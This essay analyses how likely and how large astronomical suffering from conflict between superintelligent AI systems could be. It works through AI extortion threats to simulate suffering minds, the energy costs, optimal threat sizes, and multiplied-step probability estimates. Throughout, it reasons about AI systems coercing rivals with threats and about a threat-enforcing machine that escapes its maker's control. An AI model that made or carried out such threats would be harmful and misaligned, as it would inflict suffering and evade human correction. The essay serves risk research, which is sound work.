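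But a sensible threatener seems to have little reason to demonstrate anything close to a thousandth of an astronomical threat. It can prove its capacity just as well by running a harmless program. One mind running for a minute is about as good evidence of sentience as a billion running for a year, and extra minds are weak evidence of what A would do later. Demonstrations might be large if targets responded to sheer size, or large in total if very many threateners each made a small one. Otherwise, poor verification seems more likely to discourage threats than to make threateners replace bluffs with astronomical demonstrations.

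This conclusion holds only if threateners know how unconvincing their proofs are. If A thinks its proof has a 60% chance of convincing B when the real chance is 10%, A will bind itself, and nine times out of ten it will end up running the minds. An early system that understood its own commitments well, but had little experience of how they looked to a rival, could easily make this mistake.

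## What suffering costs to produce, and how large an executed threat could be

Running minds that suffer uses energy that a threatener could have used for its own goals, and the threatener has other ways to pressure a rival. Skeptics therefore doubt that it would threaten to cause suffering, or that it would cause much if it made such a threat.

### Suffering compared with other threats

Destroying resources hurts almost any target, because agents need matter and energy whatever their goals, whereas causing suffering hurts only a target that cares about it. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers conditions for comparing the two. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the threatener can gain more than it risks losing, the target would lose less by giving in than by refusing, and the threat harms the target much more than the threatener. If Alice can spend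 $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, the harm to Bob is 20 times her cost. If destroying it would cost Alice her own $10,000, Bob would have little reason to believe her threat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A can use 5 units of resources either to destroy 50 units of B's resources or to create suffering. Destruction makes B lose 10 times what A uses, whatever B wants. If B wants only paperclips, suffering does it no harm. If B counts the suffering as a loss of 20, destruction is still the better threat. Suffering becomes the better threat only if B cares enough to count it as a loss of more than 50. If B counts it as a loss of 1,000, as in the surrogate goal example, B loses 200 times what A uses. The skeptics are therefore probably right about most pairs of agents, but a threatener can choose its threat to suit its target.

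Even against a humane target, A may not need to threaten suffering. If A demands something worth 10 to B, a threat to destroy property worth 50 to B is large enough. But B can defend its factories, and attacking them would probably start a war. A can create suffering on its own computers, in territory it controls. Withholding resources from B is safer than destroying B's, but A then loses the benefits of trade, and B may find another supplier.

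Baumann suggests that potential targets should hide or misrepresent their values so that a threatener can't find the most effective threat. This would be difficult for a system that has spent years openly protecting people, or one that others insist on inspecting before they sign agreements with it.

Another of Baumann's suggestions, reducing the differences between agents' values, looks more promising. If A minded the suffering just 1% as much as B does, A would lose 15 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat. A threat to gain 10 would then be worth making only if the chance of refusal was below 40%, instead of about 67%. If A minded it 10% as much, the limit would be about 9%. Developers could prevent many such threats by giving AI systems even a mild dislike of suffering, as long as the dislike survived later changes to the systems' goals.

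### Whether the opposite of an alien goal is bad

The LessWrong commenter who thought research on AI bargaining was pointless also argued more broadly that most goals an AI system might have are alien to us and morally neutral to achieve, so achieving their opposites should be neutral too. If one system wants paperclips, a rival that wants to hurt it will destroy paperclips, and nobody needs to care. The commenter was therefore untroubled by wars between such systems, even frequent ones, and added that even when humans with decent values have fought humans without them, the suffering was never bad enough to justify giving up the world to stop it.

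This argument is convincing when both systems have alien goals, although the fighting could still hurt bystanders. The respondent was worried about a different case, in which some powerful system is at least as well aligned with human values as GPT-4 seems to be, and a system with alien goals could target it with threats.

The commenter also suggested that people worried about s-risks should focus on AI systems that care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to keep them happy. In doing so, the commenter concedes that systems with partly human values are plausible. Which threats would work on such a system depends on which human values it has. A system that valued human lives but was indifferent to human pain would give in to a threat to kill people, but not to a threat to torture them.

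If ten powerful systems each had an independent 10% chance of caring about suffering, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. These figures are invented too, and real systems would be less independent, since developers copy one another's methods. Humane systems could still make the world better overall, since a powerful one might prevent far more suffering than it attracted.

### How many minds the energy could run

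The amount of suffering from an executed threat depends on the power committed, the power each mind needs, and how long the minds run:

mind-years of suffering = (power committed ÷ power per mind) × years.

A mind-year is a year in the life of one mind, and the formula leaves out how intense the suffering is.

The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a human brain runs on about 20. If a threatener used one millionth of the Sun's output and needed 20 watts for each mind, it could run about 1.9 × 10^19 minds at once, over two billion times today's human population. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) uses the same method and finds that 1% of the Sun's output could support about 10^23 digital lives. This is consistent with the figure above, since 1% is ten thousand times one millionth.

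Newberry cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average (a guess for illustration), their lives add up to 3 trillion years. The minds in this example would live through that many years in about five seconds.

The 20-watt assumption is easy to question, because no computer comes close to running a human mind on so little power. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 calculations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method he trusts most gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. The V100, a graphics chip he mentions, performs up to 10^14 calculations per second and draws about 300 watts, so at his central estimate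 a mind would need ten chips and 3,000 watts. The table repeats the solar calculation with V100 chips.

| Calculations per second for each mind | Power for each mind | Minds run on a millionth of the Sun's output | Compared with today's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 30 watts | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.5 billion times |
| 10^15 | 3,000 watts | 1.3 × 10^17 | 15 million times |
| 10^17 | 300,000 watts | 1.3 × 10^15 | 150,000 times |
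| 10^21 | 3 billion watts | 1.3 × 10^11 | 15 times |

The V100 dates from 2017, newer chips do more computation per watt, and the brain shows that 20 watts can be enough. A larger uncertainty is that Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, and a mind that only has to suffer could do without most of them. But if suffering depends on biological details that don't affect those abilities, simulating it could take far more computing.

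The threatener's location also matters, because it limits the energy available. Newberry calculates that 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could support 140 trillion digital lives. (The calculation uses 12 watts per life, although the text gives 20, which would yield about 85 trillion.) At 20 watts, a millionth of that sunlight would run about 8.5 billion minds, roughly today's human population. Suffering on that scale would be horrific but far from astronomical. A threatener confined to one planet would have to use a large share of its energy to produce suffering on a cosmic scale, while one that controlled a star would need only a tiny share.

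A cap on the share still limits how much the threat adds to the suffering in the world. If 1% of the Sun's output supported ordinary lives, there would be 10,000 ordinary lives for every tortured mind. If each ordinary life contained a ten-thousandth as much suffering as a tortured one, ordinary lives would contain as much suffering in total as the tortured minds. Whether the threat counted as an s-risk would then depend on how good ordinary lives had become.

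Forethought worries about executed threats partly because some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would make up for them. Pain requires only a certain state of mind, while a life that humans would call good seems to require many things at once. But nobody knows whether the good things really take more resources. Meeting those extra requirements might be complicated without using much energy, and minds designed for happiness might produce it as efficiently as others produce pain.

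### How large a threat would be worth making

A millionth of the Sun's output over a year equals about 32 seconds of its total output. A paperclip maximizer that controlled the Sun and used that much to carry out a threat would lose about half a minute's production. If the dispute was over 1% of the Sun's output, that loss would be small by comparison. The other uses a system has for its resources are therefore a good reason to expect threats to take a small share of them, but not to expect few victims.

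Baumann points out that a bigger threat takes more resources to carry out, so a threatener that can choose the size of its threat won't necessarily make it as large as possible. Suppose A demands 10 units of resources, and B is less likely to refuse when the threatened harm is greater. The chances of refusal in the table are invented. The last two columns give A's average gain when each unit of resources it uses causes 200 units of harm, and when each unit causes 20,000.

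| Harm threatened | Chance that B refuses | A's gain if suffering is expensive | A's gain if suffering is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| 200 | 20% | 7.80 | 8.00 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 8.50 | 9.00 |
| 4,000 | 7% | 7.90 | 9.29 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 4.50 | 9.45 |

A does best to threaten 1,000 units of suffering when suffering takes many resources to produce, and 20,000 when it takes few. The average suffering A inflicts per threat rises from 100 to 1,000, even though A uses fewer resources. Better computers would therefore make the threats larger. This result depends on B becoming less likely to refuse as the threat grows. If B refused regardless of the threat's size, for example because of a fixed policy, A would gain nothing by threatening more.

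The threat must at least outweigh the demand. Suppose A demands 1% of the Sun's output, which B would have used to run happy minds. If B thinks one suffering mind cancels out one happy mind, A must threaten to use as much output as it hopes to gain, which is hardly worthwhile. If B thinks one suffering mind outweighs 1,000 happy ones, A needs to threaten to use only 0.001% of the Sun's output, enough to run about 1.9 × 10^20 suffering minds. At a ratio of 300 million, which one proponent would accept, the number falls to about 6 × 10^14.

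So the more a target dreads suffering, the less of it a threatener has to threaten. But even the last figure is tens of thousands of times today's population. The minimum threat rises with the stakes, so a dispute over astronomical resources could involve an astronomical threat. It also rises with the target's doubt that the threat is real. If B thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is, A has to threaten 100 times as much.

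A threatener can also threaten a small risk of a large harm. If B would lose 1,000, a 2% risk of that is worse than giving up 10. The economists Schwarz and Sonin (2004) model an aggressor that can't commit itself, and find that its bargaining power increases dramatically if it can take a visible step that might lead to war. In our example, threatening B with a 2% risk instead of a certainty would reduce the average harm after a refusal from 1,000 to 20. It would also reduce A's average loss from 5 to 0.1, so A might make such threats much more often.

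### Why cheap threats are easier to believe

In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg observed that threats are implausible because carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. This helps the skeptics if producing suffering takes a lot of energy. A target can reasonably doubt that its rival will give up all of a star's energy for nothing, but it has much less reason to doubt that the rival will give up half a minute of the star's output.

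Political scientists disagree about whether a threat is more convincing when it is cheap to carry out. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* reviews a 2016 book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain. She argues that drones, contractors and allies have made force so cheap for the United States that its threats no longer show determination, because a government that hardly cared about the outcome could make the same threats. Sechser asks why anyone would doubt a country's willingness to do something cheap and easy.

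The historical evidence is too thin to settle this. Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but she has only 19 cases. Sechser thinks three of the Cold War successes are doubtful, and without them the Cold War rate falls to 27%. Amy Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2018) reports a survey of 259 foreign military officers, who found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed.

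Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi believed that the United States would use some force, but expected it to withdraw soon afterwards. Sechser concludes that using force was still too burdensome for the United States, which was unwilling to sustain a long ground war. Drones change this because a country can more easily keep using them, as Zegart explains in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Simulated suffering might also take few resources to start and to continue, so a target couldn't count on its rival losing interest.

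*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that cheap weapons help a strong state make credible threats against a weak one, but make little difference between states that can badly damage each other. This favors the skeptics, because the argument that conflict would cause astronomical suffering assumes systems of comparable power. If the threatened system would retaliate, the system making the threat would lose more from the retaliation than from the computing needed to carry out the threat, so cheaper computing would do little to make the threat more believable.

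Without retaliation, threats that take few resources to carry out are also harder to deter. Suppose A would gain 10 if the target gave in, and would lose only 0.05, instead of 5, by carrying out the threat. A would then gain on average from making the threat as long as the chance of refusal was below 99.5%, rather than two-thirds. It could threaten one target after another and still come out ahead, even if nearly all of them refused and it carried out the threat each time.

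### How long the suffering could last

A LessWrong commenter argued that no war lasts forever, and the respondent answered that finite wars were bad enough to deserve a lot of attention. If a millionth of the Sun's output can produce in five seconds as many years of experience as all of human history, carrying out a threat doesn't need to last forever to be a catastrophe.

But there is good reason to expect the suffering to be short. Once B has refused, both sides would be better off at every moment if A stopped, and B might even offer A something to stop. The suffering continues only if A values it for its own sake, hopes it will still make B or others give in, or can't stop it. The last case is the most troubling, because the kind of successor that makes a threat believable might go on running the minds long after A and B had settled everything else.

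A might instead commit to a fixed term. This would rule out endless suffering but not limit the total, because running 1.9 × 10^19 minds for a year takes the same energy as running a hundredth as many for a century. If A thought rivals might interfere, it would have a reason to run more minds for a shorter time.

Rivals would certainly try to interfere. B could attack A's computers, and so could anyone else who objected to the suffering. Suppose they had a 50% chance of succeeding each day, so that the minds in the solar example ran for two days on average. Those minds would still live through about 10^17 mind-years, roughly 35,000 times the years lived by all humans in history. To keep the total small, rivals would have to stop the minds from starting or shut them down almost at once. The prospect of an attack could do more good than the attack itself, by deterring A from carrying out the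 threat.

A threat that works may also remain in force for a long time. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, where nobody can make binding promises, the weaker side does better to appease the aggressor with continuous payments than with a single one. If B paid A this way, the danger would last as long as the payments, and any interruption could bring the threat back.

The Sun will shine steadily for about five billion years, so a binding order wouldn't run out of energy for a long time. But the machine carrying out the order would have to survive attacks from B, refuse every offer to stop, and resist A itself if A changed its mind. A machine that could do all this for thousands of years would be powerful in its own right, and the risk of creating a rival that A couldn't control would give A good reason not to build it. That risk might deter A much more than the loss of half a minute's energy.

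## Multiplying the steps: what a combined probability shows

A dispute between powerful AI systems ends in astronomical suffering by the conflict pathway only if all six steps of the chain happen. The chance of that is the chance of step 1, times the chance of step 2 if step 1 has happened, times the chance of step 3 if the first two have happened, and so on:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

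Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, because the steps affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all targets always refuse threats, so they have only a 10% chance of receiving one. The other half give in 90% of the time and have a 90% chance of receiving one. Averaged over all targets, the chance of receiving a threat is 50% and the chance of refusing one is 55%. Multiplying these gives 27.5%, but the true chance of a refused threat is 9.5%, because most threats go to targets that usually give in. The right second factor is the chance of refusal once a threat has arrived, which is 19%. A skeptic could also get a figure that is far too low, 1%, by multiplying the first group's 10% chance of receiving a threat by the second group's 10% chance of refusing one.

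Two more illustrations show how quickly small differences add up. Neither is an estimate.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.006% |

Two people who held these views would differ by a factor of 2.5 on each step, since one would give it a 50% chance and the other 20%. That is a mild disagreement about any single step, but over six steps it compounds to a factor of about 240 (2.5 to the power of 6). If they disagreed about only two of the steps, their combined probabilities would differ by a factor of about 6.

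### Published estimates

Hardly anyone has published a probability for s-risks. Someone replying in the forum thread *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks* knows of no public estimates, but reports that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between AGIs the most concerning s-risk. In another thread, *How likely are s-risks*, someone asks for rough probabilities and is told that there is no consensus, and that people commonly consider s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The person then asks for at least an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

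Researchers on the subject are no more specific, and none of the three sources here gives a figure. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) finds it hard to argue that the probability is tiny enough to cancel out the scale of the harm. Forethought worries about even small risks of executed threats, while 80,000 Hours considers such outcomes much less likely than extinction.

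The main exception is *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, which gives perhaps a 90% chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several advanced AI systems develop side by side. It puts s-risks at 1–10% as likely as such a takeoff, and says anything from 0.1% to 10% seems about right for the period up to shortly after the first superintelligence. The two ranges don't quite match, since 1–10% of 90% is 0.9–9%. They cover s-risks from AI in general, but the author thinks preventing these mostly means preventing conflict between AI systems, so the estimates are probably close to what they would be for conflict alone.

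If we treat it as one, the 90% roughly corresponds to step 1, and the remaining five steps together have a 1–10% chance. Those five steps would then need to average about 40% to 63% each. Even the bottom of the overall range, 0.1%, implies an average of about 26%. The author calls the post "quick-and-dirty" and doesn't go through the steps, so these averages may be higher than the probabilities the author would give the steps individually.

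Several better-known figures measure different things, though they look comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of the audience at a Harvard event with those of AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six premises, as the chain does, to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity.

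| Who | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Author of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* | S-risk by shortly after superintelligence | 0.1–10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same | Mean 50.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 5% for each of the 24 risks |
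| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |

None of these is much evidence about s-risks. A million deaths is nowhere near astronomical suffering, and Saeri and colleagues used harm categories that don't directly include harm to AI systems, so the suffering of minds created in order to suffer would hardly be counted. They did ask about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the experts struggled to fit their answers to the categories. The gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience is a reason to be cautious about all such numbers. The audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, and people who write about s-risks are at least as self-selected.

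### Steps that share a cause

When the systems predict each other poorly, several steps become more likely at once. A threatener that can't tell who will refuse is harder to deter (step 3), and its targets refuse more of its threats (step 4). It is also more likely to have committed to a threat it would have avoided if it had known more (step 5).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that powerful systems are equally likely to be good or bad at predicting one another. If they are good at it, steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance, and if they are bad at it, each has a 70% chance. The average for each step is 40%, and multiplying the three averages gives 6.4%. But the true chance of all three is about 17%, because nearly all of it comes from the case where prediction is bad.

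The correct conditional factors are 40%, 62.5% and about 69%. They rise because each step is evidence about the conditions in which the next one happens. A threat raises the probability that prediction is bad from 50% to 87.5%, and a refusal raises it further to 98%. An estimate of step 5 therefore has to be about systems that have already failed to deter each other and failed to reach a deal, rather than ordinary superintelligent systems.

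Clifton thinks that during the early development of AGI, systems may be opaque to one another, short of time and inexperienced. These conditions could be shared causes of this kind.

But the same early period makes step 6 less likely, because the systems would probably still be confined to one planet. Systems that control whole stars would have had much longer to learn how to settle disputes. It would be a mistake to combine a high probability of failed bargaining from the early period with a high probability of astronomical scale from the later one. Proponents can combine them only by arguing that early commitments last.

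A single product can also hide how unsure we are about each factor. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. The essay is about AGI getting out of control, but the point applies here. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to be nearly certain (95%) or nearly ruled out (5%), depending on facts about superintelligent systems that nobody knows yet. The average for each step is 50%, so if the six unknown facts are independent, the combined probability is again 1.6%. But in a typical case, with three steps of each kind, the chance is about 0.01%. In one case out of 64, all six steps are nearly certain and the chance is 74%, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the 1.6%.

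If a single unknown fact settled all six steps, the combined probability would be 74% half the time and practically zero otherwise, averaging 37%. No real fact is likely to settle all six, because whether several systems exist has little to do with whether they predict each other well. Still, assumptions about shared causes can change the combined probability as much as the estimates for each step.

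### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall, using the same calculation as in the first illustration. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while the odds on prediction markets were 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

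Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example to attack the approach, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's low figure in August may not have been wrong, since Trump's success surprised many people, and the likelier error was in the later stages. If Trump had passed the first four, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance at the last two should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know to make this adjustment seldom make it large enough, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than seeing one does.

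He adds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a chain of six steps more than 26%, or a chain of ten more than 11%, however strong the evidence is. A motivated skeptic can therefore lower the total just by listing more steps. For example, we could split step 3 into three parts: the threatener wants something from the target, it prefers threatening suffering to threatening anything else, and it expects the target to believe it. Giving each part 50% reduces step 3 from 50% to 12.5%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep the original figure, the parts would have to average about 79%.

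jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. jefftk answers that he did use conditional probabilities. He thought it fairly unlikely, for instance, that running a revived person in a simulation would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also wasn't looking for reasons to say no. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He accepts that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

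His best evidence is that people routinely use the method to predict how many potential customers will get through each stage of a process, and do much better than by guessing the total. This supports the method but not its use here, because a business can count the people who drop out at each stage, whereas nobody has counted disputes between superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the method is "a doomed methodology" goes too far, because the multiplication rule is true and refusing to use it doesn't make a direct guess any better. Baumann warns of the opposite error, in which people treat a plausible assumption as nearly certain and don't add up the uncertainty. People can easily make this error when they hear a compelling story about AI conflict, and writing down six numbers is a good defense against it.

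A reasonable check is to estimate the combined probability directly as well as step by step. If the two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason is more useful than averaging them.

### Several routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of one route, and there may be others. Carlsmith got about 5% from six premises, then raised his overall estimate slightly to allow for catastrophes that didn't fit all of them. The chain of threats leaves out similar cases. A threatener might create suffering as a demonstration even when the target gives in, which skips step 4, or a faulty device might carry out a threat even after the target complies.

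Any one of the causes of conflict that Clifton lists can also be enough to reach step 4: private information, the inability to make binding promises, incompatible commitments, or a taste for conflict. If each cause had an independent 10% chance of preventing a deal, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. But if all four depended mainly on the same early opacity, they would tend to occur together, and the total would be closer to 10%. Shared causes therefore raise the combined probability when every step is required and lower it when any one route is enough.

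The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* applies the same reasoning to s-risks as a whole. It argues that digital minds, animal farming and authoritarian rule could each lead to astronomical suffering more or less independently, so the combined chance is much higher than the chance of any one of them, though nobody can calculate it precisely. That is a fair argument for taking s-risks seriously, but it does not support the conflict pathway, since factory farming, for example, could spread through space whether or not AI systems threatened one another.

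Lists of routes can mislead as easily as lists of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how somebody can commit the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy by naming many alternatives to inflate a probability. If each route is independent and has a 2% chance, five routes give about a 9.6% chance of at least one, and 50 routes give about 64%. An imaginative person can always think of another route, and few people will object to giving it 2%.

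### Many encounters over a long future

So far the calculation has assumed a single dispute. If each of n independent disputes has a probability p of ending in astronomical suffering, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1.6%, the chance passes 50% after 44 disputes, and with p at 0.006%, after about 11,000. A civilization spread over many stars might have far more disputes than that, so a skeptic who relies on a low figure for each dispute has to explain why there would be few of them. Carlsmith similarly argues that small risks accumulate over time and across the many companies and governments that deploy AI systems, and that even if most of these are careful, some probably won't be.

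However, applying the formula to the whole chain overstates the probability, because some steps aren't decided again in each dispute. Whether several comparable systems exist, and whether any of them cares about suffering, may be settled once for the whole future. In the first illustration, the chance that both steps hold is 25%. If either fails, no number of disputes will produce the outcome by this pathway. The table compares the two ways of counting.

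| Number of disputes | 0.5 at each step, all six repeat | 0.5 at each step, only steps 3–6 repeat | 0.2 at each step, all six repeat | 0.2 at each step, only steps 3–6 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 79% | 25% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 25% | 47% | 4% |

With enough repetition, the combined probability is limited by the steps that happen only once. The two views then differ by a factor of about 6 instead of 240, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about steps 1 and 2. However, the table covers only whether any threat is executed, and the more pessimistic view still implies many more executed threats.

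Disputes also aren't independent. Systems that descend from the same model, or that learned to bargain from the same examples, will tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand disputes between them may provide little more evidence than one. An early agreement could also end the series. Suppose that after each dispute that doesn't end in disaster, the parties have a 20% chance of making a lasting agreement that rules out such threats. However long the future, the chance of at least one disaster is then about 6% in the first illustration and 0.03% in the second, only four or five times the chance in a single dispute.

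One of the more important open questions is whether such an agreement is likely. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the problem of trust. But it doesn't find it obvious that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented these threats, or that the legal system would be stable. A party that expected to gain from making threats would have a reason to refuse. The agreement would also have to cover newcomers, since an AI system that never signed it could start the series again. The estimate in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* leaves out this question because it stops shortly after the first superintelligence.

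### Where the estimates differ most

No published estimate gives a separate figure for each of the six steps, so we have to infer from the arguments where people disagree. Two people who both think a step is likely can't differ on it by a large factor, since no probability exceeds 100%. If one person puts step 1 at 90% and another, who expects a single system to take over, puts it at 30%, that difference changes their totals by only a factor of 3. Disagreement over step 2 also has a small effect among people who think there is a fair chance that some powerful system will have humane values.

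The two sides' estimates differ much more when one side thinks a step is almost impossible, as the skeptics' best arguments imply for steps 3 to 5. A known refusal policy that deters half of all threateners leaves 50 times as many threats as one that deters 99%. A threatener that misjudges its targets half the time carries out 50 times as large a share of its threats as one that misjudges them 1% of the time. These figures are also invented. A skeptic can't multiply the two factors of 50, because the two arguments assume opposite kinds of target. But either factor alone would outweigh any likely disagreement about step 1, and both depend on how well superintelligent systems would know each other's intentions before committing themselves.

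People's estimates for step 6 can also differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they have different conflicts in mind. Someone who imagines two new systems fighting over data centers on Earth will estimate a probability close to zero, while a person picturing two civilizations that each control thousands of stars may estimate one close to 1. They could discover this difference quickly by saying when they expect the conflict to happen.

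## Whether rarely executed threats can still dominate expected suffering

The proponents' last reply is that expected suffering is probability multiplied by size, so a rare event can outweigh a common one. A skeptic who puts the chance of all six steps at one in 10,000 still has to answer this argument.

Rarely executed threats can still dominate expected suffering if they cause enough suffering when carried out. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a future civilization causes 1,000 units of suffering as a by-product of its industry, and a 0.1% chance that a threat is carried out and causes 1,000,000 units. The by-product adds 200 units to expected suffering and the executed threat adds 1,000, although the executed threat is 200 times less likely.

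The multiplication is right, but the result holds only if the probability stays at 0.1% however large the harm is. If hardly anyone would risk a conflict that terrible, the probability might be 0.001%, and the threat would add only 10 units to expected suffering. Whether expected suffering rises or falls as the harm grows depends on how fast the probability falls. Harm ten times as large adds more expected suffering only if it is less than ten times as rare.

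### Bigger losses and rarer clashes

The game in which two systems each demand 60 or 40 units out of 100 shows how steep the fall can be. Suppose that a clash, which used to leave both sides with nothing, now costs each of them L. Demanding 60 is then worth 60(1 − q) − Lq if the other side does so with probability q, and this equals the safe 40 when

q = 20/(60 + L).

In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each demands 60 with probability q. They clash with probability q², so each expects to lose L × q² from clashes.

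| Loss from a clash (L) | Chance that each side demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| 140 | 10% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 940 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.38 |
| 1,940 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.19 |
| 19,940 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |

The expected loss is greatest when L is 60. Beyond that, the probability of a clash falls proportionally faster than the damage rises. Once L is large, doubling it cuts the probability of a clash to about a quarter, because a clash requires both sides to gamble and each becomes about half as likely to do so. If superintelligent systems behaved like this, the worst conflicts would contribute the least to expected suffering, and the proponents' reply would fail.

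### When the probability stops falling

In this game, both sides bear the loss. A threatener that is indifferent to suffering doesn't. The next table gives the expected suffering from a clash, depending on who counts the suffering as a loss of L. A side that doesn't count it loses only 5, the cost of causing it. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Who minds the suffering | L = 140 | L = 1,940 | L = 19,940 |
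|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Only B | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Neither side | 13 | 184 | 1,888 |

If neither side minds the suffering, nothing restrains them, and expected suffering grows in proportion to L. This case describes harm to bystanders, since a threat of suffering works only if the target cares about it. The middle row is closer to a threat, and its expected suffering levels off at about 6.

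Even that result is probably too optimistic. In this equilibrium, each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent between its options, so A demands 60 less often as B's possible loss grows, even though that loss wouldn't hurt A. A real threatener would have no reason to hold back and would more likely demand 60 every time, expecting B to give in. The result would then depend on how often B refused, and a target with a fixed refusal policy might refuse however large the threat was.

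The equilibrium also requires each side to know how likely the other is to demand 60. When L is 1,940, A should demand 60 only if it thinks that chance is below 1%, and telling 0.5% from 2% takes much more evidence than telling 20% from 50%. If both sides misjudged the chance and demanded 60 in one case out of 1,000, whatever the stakes, each would lose 1.94 on average from these mistakes alone, ten times the loss in the table. With L at a million, the average loss would be 1,000. If the probability that both demand 60 has a minimum that doesn't shrink as the harm grows, the proponents' multiplication is valid again.

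Skeptics can answer that systems would check more carefully when they had more to lose. To halve that risk of one in 1,000, a system should give up as many as 500 units of value if it would lose a million in a clash, but less than 1 if it would lose 1,940. This is a good answer for mistakes that checking can find, but it doesn't cover a false assumption that both sides share, because neither would think to check it.

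Being careful also doesn't help once the demands are binding. Two systems that commit when a clash would only leave them with nothing will clash one time in nine. If the damage from a clash has grown to 1,940 by the time their demands meet, each expects to lose about 216, over 1,000 times as much as systems that knew the stakes when they committed. This version of the reply best fits the proponents' worry about early commitments, but it again requires commitments too rigid to renegotiate, even as both sides see the danger growing.

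### Pascal's mugging

Some critics object to multiplying a threat's probability by its harm, because this seems to let anyone win an argument by describing something bad enough. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number he names is far larger than a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high. One formal version of Occam's razor gives lower probability to claims that take longer computer programs to describe. But a very short program can describe a very large number, so the threatened harm grows much faster than its probability shrinks, and an agent that simply multiplied the two would pay the stranger.

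*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger promises Pascal a reward instead of making a threat. Pascal replies that the more money the mugger offers, the less likely he is to deliver, since he probably doesn't have that much. The mugger gets around this by claiming magic powers, which have no obvious limit. Pascal's reply works better against an AI system that threatens suffering, because the energy the system controls limits how many minds it can run, and a rival can estimate that energy. The threatened harm could still be astronomical, but the system can't increase it at will.

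*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the version of Pascal's mugging with a threat is easy to solve, because an agent can commit in advance to ignoring blackmail. Even if this commitment protects the target of a threat, it doesn't help someone deciding whether to work on s-risks, because nobody is threatening that person and ignoring the subject won't deter a future AI system.

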